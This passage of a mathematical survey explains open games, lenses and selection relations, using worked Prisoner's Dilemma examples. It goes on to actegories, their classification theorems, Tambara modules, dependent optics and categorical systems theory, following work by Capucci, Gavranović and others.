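If one player instead makes both choices and maximises the sum of the payoffs, the decisions and the payoff table stay the same, but the parameter port changes. It is reparametrised along a lens from ({C, D}², ℝ) to ({C, D}², ℝ²), whose forward map leaves the choices unchanged and whose backward map adds the two payoffs. The sum is 6 for (C, C), 5 for (C, D) and (D, C), and 2 for (D, D), so argmax accepts only (C, C). Equivalently, one can keep the original port and transport argmax along the same lens, which gives a selection relation on pairs of payoffs that accepts the choices with the largest sum.

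The single player's solution set is {(C, C)} only if twice the payoff for mutual cooperation exceeds the sum of the temptation payoff (for defecting against a cooperator) and the sucker's payoff (for cooperating against a defector). The paper gives this solution set without stating the condition. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 7, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, and two separate players still end at (D, D). But the payoffs now sum to 6 for (C, C), 7 for (C, D) and (D, C), and 2 for (D, D), so the single player accepts either (C, D) or (D, C).

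The answer changes again with a lens whose forward map copies one move into both decisions, as in weight tying. The player can then choose only between (C, C) and (D, D). Their payoffs sum to 6 and 2, so the player picks (C, C) however large the temptation payoff is.

Ghani's 2025 paper also gives a way to measure how close the other outcomes are to equilibrium. Ghani relaxes a selection relation by a tolerance t. The relaxed relation accepts x in the situation k if the original accepts x in some situation that differs from k by at most t at every choice. For argmax, this means accepting any move within 2t of the best. Ghani proved that, for finite sets of moves, relaxing a Nash product gives the same result as relaxing each player's relation separately, so we can again check the table one player at a time. With the original payoffs and t = ½, (C, D) and (D, C) become acceptable alongside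 (D, D), because the cooperating player would gain only 1 by switching. Mutual cooperation becomes acceptable at t = 1. For games in sequence, Ghani proved only one of the two inclusions needed for equality.

The diagrams in the 2021 account are partly informal. They show the lens in the lower half and the selection relations above it, as if the relations were states connected to the parameter port. Capucci and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that selection relations are not states in the category of lenses. They suggest that a larger category might make them states, or that a reader can treat the upper halves of the diagrams as labels on the boundary.

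### Games drawn as trees

*Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) applies the new definition to extensive-form games, which game theorists draw as trees. Each internal node belongs to a player, each branch is a move, and each leaf lists the payoffs. The translation turns each internal node into a single decision that gives one copy of the payoffs to the player and sends another back to whoever moved earlier. An operator called external choice then connects the decision to the subtrees below it. Players need a strategy for every subtree but receive rewards only from the one that play reaches.

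A reparametrisation then collects all of one player's decisions into a single strategy, which can change the equilibria. In one of the paper's examples, three players each choose L or R, and (L, L, L) is an equilibrium even though the first and third players always receive the same payoff. If one person makes both the first and third players' decisions, (L, L, L) is no longer an equilibrium, because that person can gain by changing both at once.

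Trees can also represent hidden information. In a tree for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second prisoner has one node after C and another after D. A prisoner who could see the first move would have four strategies, since each node allows two moves. Without that information, the prisoner must make the same move at both nodes, so only two strategies remain. The translation enforces this with the copy map from weight tying, but changes the backward half. It returns the reward unchanged instead of adding two copies, because any one play reaches only one of the two nodes.

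The selection relations come last because there is no canonical way to carry them through reparametrisation or choice. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues proved that if each player's selection relation is argmax and the Nash product combines these relations, the equilibria of the translated game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the tree, with or without hidden information. They left infinite trees to future work, along with stricter solution concepts such as subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

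Open games do not cover every way of combining games. *Game Petri Nets* (2026) distinguishes open games from methods that nest one game inside another or let players choose policies for a base game. It treats open games as a complementary tool for describing information flow.

### Putting the players' reasoning inside the game

In *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games* (2023), Capucci criticised the approach he had helped to develop. In the study of narrative, "diegetic" describes whatever exists inside the world of a story, such as dialogue but not a voiceover. The players' reasoning in the 2021 games is non-diegetic, because the lens describes moves and payoffs, but someone must then extract the function K and test it against a selection relation. The coplay function also rarely does anything useful. Capucci's most serious objection is that the framework defines agents as systems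 connected to the parameter port, but nothing is connected there in these games, so "open games with agency" have no agents by that definition. He thanks Gavranović for insisting on the flaws in this use of selection functions.

His solution is to send whole payoff functions backward instead of single payoffs. Suppose that the players follow ω̄ from the state x̄, and that a payoff function u arrives from the right. The backward pass returns two functions:

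- The player at this stage receives ω ↦ u(P(ω, x̄)), which shows the effect of changing strategy.
- The previous stage receives x ↦ u(P(ω̄, x)), which shows the effect of arriving in a different state.

A player is now a lens. Its forward map passes on the current strategy, and its backward map takes a payoff function and returns the set of strategies the player would accept. This puts the upper half of the diagram inside the formal system, in the same position as gradient descent in a learner.

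Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma currently cooperate. Each receives the function C ↦ 3, D ↦ 5 and returns {D}, so the whole system sends (C, C) to {(D, D)}. It also sends (D, D) to {(D, D)}. Capucci proved that a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it belongs to the set the system returns for it, so (D, D) is the only Nash equilibrium in this game.

This changes the comparison with backpropagation. Hedges had said that games differ from learners in having counterfactuals, but Capucci argues that gradients are counterfactual too. The error signal of −4 in the two-layer network stands for the function v ↦ −4v, which estimates how the loss would change if the output changed by a small amount v. Because the function is linear, one number specifies it. In a game, the corresponding function can take any values, so the player has to receive the whole function. Capucci (2022),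 in *Diegetic representation of feedback in open games*, a talk about the same work, makes the resemblance closer by subtracting the current payoff. At (C, C), each player then receives C ↦ 0, D ↦ 2, which gives the change in payoff that each move would bring.

The remaining difference is in how the feedback is divided among several parameters. In the network, the estimated effect of changing both weights is −12v₁ − 8v₂. The first layer receives −12v₁ and the second −8v₂, which sum to the total. In a game, a map that Capucci calls the Nashator gives each player a slice of the joint payoff function in which the other player's strategy stays fixed. At (D, D), the slices cover the outcomes (D, D), (C, D) and (D, C). Neither slice includes (C, C), so neither player can tell from their slice that both would do better by changing together.

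Without the Nashator, the two players receive the whole function and can act as a coalition. Capucci points out that there is a canonical way to break up a coalition but none to form one, because the members have to agree on how to divide the payoffs. Adding the payoffs, as in the one-player Prisoner's Dilemma, is one such agreement.

Capucci says these ideas are not fully formed. For simplicity, the paper uses the same set of payoffs at every stage, which lets all players see one another's payoffs and makes it awkward to combine games with different numbers of players. The paper also doesn't give a general account of how the equilibria of a large game follow from those of its parts, which he left to later work.

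## What does the theory of actegories add?

To model two players who move at the same time, or two networks that run side by side, we must place parametrised processes in parallel. In 2021, Capucci and colleagues could justify this only by assuming that the product of parameters commutes exactly, so that M ⊗ N and N ⊗ M are the same object. They conceded that this assumption rarely holds in practice.

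Suppose one two-layer network has weights w₁ and w₂ and another has weights v₁ and v₂. Building each network first and then placing them side by side gives the parameter ((w₂, w₁), (v₂, v₁)). Placing the layers side by side first and then connecting them gives ((w₂, v₂), (w₁, v₁)). The interchange law requires these two results to be equal, but they list the weights in different orders. Capucci and colleagues believed that a bicategory would solve the problem in general. In a bicategory, the two results need only agree up to an invertible 2-cell, such as the reparametrisation that swaps the middle two weights. But they did not work out which properties of the parameters and the action this requires.

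Much of Capucci and Gavranović's *Actegories for the Working Amthematician* collects known definitions that were scattered across several fields under inconsistent names. The related theory of module categories was better organised, but it relies on vector-space structure that categories of measurable spaces or manifolds lack. Most of what Capucci and Gavranović claim as new concerns how actegories combine with each other and with monoidal products. This includes the definitions of monoidal and distributive actegories and three classification theorems, which they credit Rischel with suggesting.

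### Actions that respect parallel composition

Let ⊗ be the product of parameters in **M** and ⊠ the product of objects in **C**. The extra ingredient is a map called the mixed interchanger:

(M ⊗ N) • (X ⊠ Y) → (M • X) ⊠ (N • Y).

When ⊗, • and ⊠ are all the cartesian product of sets, the interchanger sends ((m, n), (x, y)) to ((m, x), (n, y)), pairing each parameter with its own input. Given processes φ: M • X → X₂ and ψ: N • Y → Y₂, the parallel process has parameter M ⊗ N and applies the interchanger, then φ ⊠ ψ. For example, two layers that multiply their inputs x and y by weights w and v produce wx and vy when run in parallel.

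Parallel composition in **Para**(**C**) requires exactly this map. Given the interchanger, the formula above defines the parallel process. Conversely, the identity on M • X is a process from X to M • X with parameter M, and the identity on N • Y is a process from Y to N • Y with parameter N. Placing these two processes in parallel gives back the interchanger.

A monoidal actegory is an actegory with an invertible interchanger that satisfies coherence laws. To write down these laws, we need a way to turn (M ⊗ M′) ⊗ (N ⊗ N′) into (M ⊗ N) ⊗ (M′ ⊗ N′), the same swap we needed for the two networks. A braiding on **M**, which is a coherent family of isomorphisms M ⊗ N ≅ N ⊗ M, provides it. Swapping twice need not return everything to its starting position, and when it always does, the category is symmetric. A braiding on the parameters is therefore enough to make **Para**(**C**) a monoidal bicategory,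 even without exact commutativity.

Capucci and Gavranović give only a short argument for this. In *Contextful Arrows via Wreath Products*, Capucci and Myers (2024) described the result as folklore and derived it from a general theorem, for a version of **Para** that is a double category.

The same structure lets us place optics side by side. If two optics have residuals M and N, the parallel optic has residual M ⊗ N. Its backward half uses the interchanger to give each process its own memory and feedback. Its forward half produces (M • Y) ⊠ (N • B). In a monoidal actegory, the inverse of the interchanger regroups this as (M ⊗ N) • (Y ⊠ B). Capucci and Gavranović also state the result for interchangers without inverses, but the forward half would then need a separate map.

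### Classifying the compatible actions

A monoidal action contains less information than it seems to. Let E be the unit of ⊠. Then

M • X ≅ M • (E ⊠ X) ≅ (M • E) ⊠ X,

so the objects M • E determine the whole action up to isomorphism. Writing F(M) for M • E gives a monoidal functor F: **M** → **C**, and acting by M is the same as multiplying by F(M).

The converse fails in general. Any monoidal functor F defines an action by M • X = F(M) ⊠ X, but the interchanger has to turn F(M) ⊠ F(N) ⊠ X ⊠ Y into F(M) ⊠ X ⊠ F(N) ⊠ Y, which requires moving F(N) past X. The Drinfeld centre of **C** provides the isomorphisms needed for this. Its objects are pairs (Z, v), where Z is an object of **C** and v is a coherent choice of isomorphisms Z ⊠ X ≅ X ⊠ Z, one for every X.

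If **C** is itself braided, we can also ask the action to respect that braiding, and **M** must then be symmetric. The classifying category is now the symmetric centre, which contains the objects whose double swap with every other object is the identity. In a symmetric category this includes every object. Capucci and Gavranović's three theorems are:

| Product on **C** | Product on **M** | Compatible actions correspond to |
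|---|---|---|
| monoidal | braided | monoidal functors from **M** to the Drinfeld centre of **C** |
| braided | symmetric | braided functors from **M** to the symmetric centre of **C** |
| symmetric | symmetric | braided functors from **M** to **C** |

A braided functor is a monoidal functor that sends one braiding to the other. The first theorem needs this condition too, although the paper omits it. Without it, the two ways to move F(M) past F(N), one from the braiding on **M** and one from v, could differ.

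Invertible 2 × 2 matrices give a small example. Treat each matrix as an object, let ⊠ be matrix multiplication, and allow only identity morphisms, so that every isomorphism is an equation. Let the parameters be the whole numbers under addition, and fix a matrix A. Then n • X = AⁿX defines an action, because adding exponents multiplies powers. For the action to be monoidal, we need

Aᵐ⁺ⁿXY = AᵐXAⁿY

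for all m, n, X and Y. Setting m = 0 and n = 1 and cancelling Y leaves AX = XA, so A must commute with every invertible matrix.

- If A = 2I, both sides are 2X, and the action is monoidal.
- Let A be the shear with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let X have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Then AX has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), but XA has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the action is not monoidal.

The Drinfeld centre here is the ordinary centre of the group, which consists of the nonzero multiples of I. In a category with more morphisms, commuting is extra data rather than a yes-or-no property, because the same object may have several choices of v.

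The example also clarifies a remark in the 2021 paper, where Capucci and colleagues said without proof that a symmetric monoidal actegory is equivalent to a monoidal functor **M** → **C**. The remark concerned symmetric categories, and for these it follows from the third theorem, provided that the functor respects the swap. It would be false for a general monoidal category **C**, because the powers of the shear define such a functor but the resulting action is not monoidal.

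A modeller can use the third theorem to specify an action by assigning each parameter an object of **C**. For example, probability spaces act on measurable spaces by the product, and the corresponding functor sends each probability space to its underlying measurable space. Capucci and Myers used the theorem to connect **Para** with 2012 work by Hermida and Tennent, who had built a category of parametrised maps from a symmetric monoidal functor instead of an action.

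### Distributive actions and mixed optics

In a monoidal action, each parameter goes to one factor of a product. In a distributive action, a single parameter goes to both:

M • (X ⊞ Y) ≅ (M • X) ⊞ (M • Y).

On sets, the cartesian product distributes in this way over the disjoint union. A dial position together with "either an x or a y" is either a dial position with an x or a dial position with a y. The cartesian product does not distribute over itself. If M has two elements and X and Y have one each, then M × (X × Y) has two elements and (M × X) × (M × Y) has four.

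When parameters can be copied and discarded, a distributive action also gives a one-way interchanger. On sets, it sends ((m, n), x) to (m, x) and ((m, n), y) to (n, y), so it keeps the parameter for the case that occurs and discards the other. This gives **Para** a second way to combine processes, the external choice used to translate game trees.

Distributive actions also explain how to combine lenses with prisms, the optics that branch. Suppose a customer record may contain a phone number, and a phone number may contain an extension. The first optic splits a record into C ⊔ (M × Y). Here C holds the records without a number, Y is the set of phone numbers and M holds the rest of the record. The second splits a phone number into D ⊔ (N × Z), where D holds the numbers without an extension and Z is the set of extensions. Substituting one into the other and distributing M gives

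C ⊔ (M × (D ⊔ (N × Z))) ≅ (C ⊔ (M × D)) ⊔ ((M × N) × Z).

The composite has the same form as its parts. One part of its residual covers all records without an extension, and the other holds what surrounds the extension when there is one. Optics of this form are called affine traversals, and Capucci and Gavranović proved that the rule for combining residuals,

(C, M) ⊚ (D, N) = (C ⊞ (M • D), M ⊗ N),

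is a monoidal product for every distributive action. It is the rule for composing functions of the form c + mx. For example, 5 + 2(3 + 4x) = 11 + 8x, so (5, 2) and (3, 4) combine to give (11, 8).

Capucci and Gavranović get both kinds of action from the same idea, which is to define a monoidal product inside the world of actegories. There are two ways to pair one actegory with another. The cartesian product leads to distributive actions, and the tensor product, which lets a parameter move freely from one factor to the other, leads back to monoidal actegories.

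### Tambara modules

Tambara theory is the largest omission that Capucci and Gavranović name. A Tambara module J assigns a set J(X, Y) to each pair of objects, and we can think of its elements as evidence that X and Y are related. By definition, evidence relating X to Y must also yield evidence relating M • X to M • Y, for every parameter M.

*Tambara Equipment* (Milewski, 2026), written for programmers and following an article by Mateusz Stroiński, describes a double category whose objects are actegories. Its two kinds of morphism are Tambara modules and functors that preserve the action. Capucci and Gavranović had mentioned this structure, called a proarrow equipment, but left it out of their survey.

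For programmers, Tambara modules simplify the composition of optics, which otherwise requires regrouping the residuals at every step. In a later post, Milewski (2026) explains that an optic from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) amounts to a consistent family of functions J(Y, Y′) → J(X, X′), one for each Tambara module J. These families compose as ordinary functions, without explicit residuals. The result holds for any monoidal action, so the post needs only plain actegories, which Milewski (2026) had introduced with Haskell code in June. It does not use monoidal actegories or the classification theorems.

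### Parameters and feedback that depend on the data

In an actegory, the same parameters are available for every object, and in an optic, the feedback has the same type after every output, but often both should vary. In chess, for example, the legal moves depend on the position. Capucci and Gavranović also left out such dependent types, but suggested that actions of bicategories or double categories could handle them.

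This suggestion came from Braithwaite, Capucci and colleagues (2021), in *Fibre optics*, an extended abstract that Gavranović co-wrote. They wanted to unify optics with dependent lenses, in which the type of feedback depends on the output. In their simplest version, the ends of an optic are families of pairs, (Xᵢ, X′ᵢ) and (Yⱼ, Y′ⱼ), and the residual is a matrix with an entry Mᵢⱼ for each i and j. Residuals compose by matrix multiplication:

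(MN)ᵢₖ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ ⊗ Nⱼₖ.

The sum means that the composite remembers which intermediate case j occurred, and the product means that it keeps what both stages stored.

The abstract also describes ordinary optics in a new way, by matching forward and backward processes that have the same residual. The backward processes come from **Para** and the forward ones from its mirror image, **Copara**, in which the extra object is part of the output. In ordinary optics, the residuals form a monoidal category, which amounts to a bicategory with one object. For dependent optics, Braithwaite and colleagues use a bicategory with many objects instead, so that the available residuals can depend on the two ends of the optic. They conjectured that dependent lenses fit a similar pattern in any category with finite limits, and did not yet know whether the most general version gave anything new. *Dependent Optics*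 (2022) is another attempt at the same problem.

Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues later developed an approach that starts from fibrations instead of actions, in *On a Fibrational Construction for Optics, Lenses, and Dialectica Categories* (2024). A fibration is a family of categories indexed by the objects of another category. Reversing the morphisms inside each category in the family, but not those between the indices, produces processes that go forward and then back. They show that a single fibration gives lenses, while a tower of two fibrations gives both optics and the Dialectica categories that de Paiva introduced as models of linear logic.

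Capucci and Myers instead kept actions and made the parameters depend on the object. They call the result a contextad. In the chess example, P(a) would be the set of legal moves in position a, and a process f would send a position a and a move p to the position f(a, p). To play two moves, we need a p in P(a) and then a q in P(f(a, p)), because the second move must be legal after the first. An ordinary actegory is the special case in which every object has the same parameters and the maps that regroup them are invertible.

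They proved that the generalised **Para** construction is a wreath product, which Lack and Street introduced in 2002 as a way of combining algebraic structures. Because the proof does not depend on special features of ordinary categories, it also works when the categories carry extra structure, such as a monoidal product, and the resulting double category inherits that structure. They used this to obtain the folklore result about parallel composition.

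### Maps between systems

Actegories describe how to build a controlled system, but not what it does over time. Capucci and Myers's 2023 conference slides, *Constructing triple categories of cybernetic processes*, restate the 2021 framework with three ingredients: a symmetric monoidal category of control processes, a symmetric monoidal actegory of processes to control, and a set of possible controllers for each control port. For games, the controllers are selection functions. For learners, they are linear maps that turn a gradient into a change of weights, such as multiplication by −0.01.

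To describe behaviour, they replaced the action with an earlier version of a contextad and added maps between systems. The result is a triple category, which has three kinds of morphism. The solutions of a differential equation with a controller are exactly the maps into it from a clock (the equation dx/dt = 1). For games in Capucci's diegetic style, with fixed payoffs and a fixed starting state, the maps from a trivial system correspond to Nash equilibria.

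Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, moved further from the original framework. They place the 2021 paper among approaches that treat systems as morphisms in a symmetric monoidal bicategory. These approaches allow maps only between systems with the same interfaces, but a trajectory has to describe what happens at the interface as well as inside the system. These approaches also require dividing every interface into inputs and outputs.

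Libkind and Myers call their alternative a module of systems. It still has one structure acting on another, but interactions act on the systems themselves, whereas in an actegory parameters act on the objects at the ends of a process. Applying an interaction to a system produces a new system with a new interface. To connect two systems, a modeller first places them in parallel, without any contact, and then applies an interaction that links them.

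Lenses remain in this theory as one kind of interaction. They connect Moore machines, whose output depends only on their current state. Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes that consume and produce resources, interact in a different way. A wiring diagram glues their ports together, and no port has to be an input or an output.
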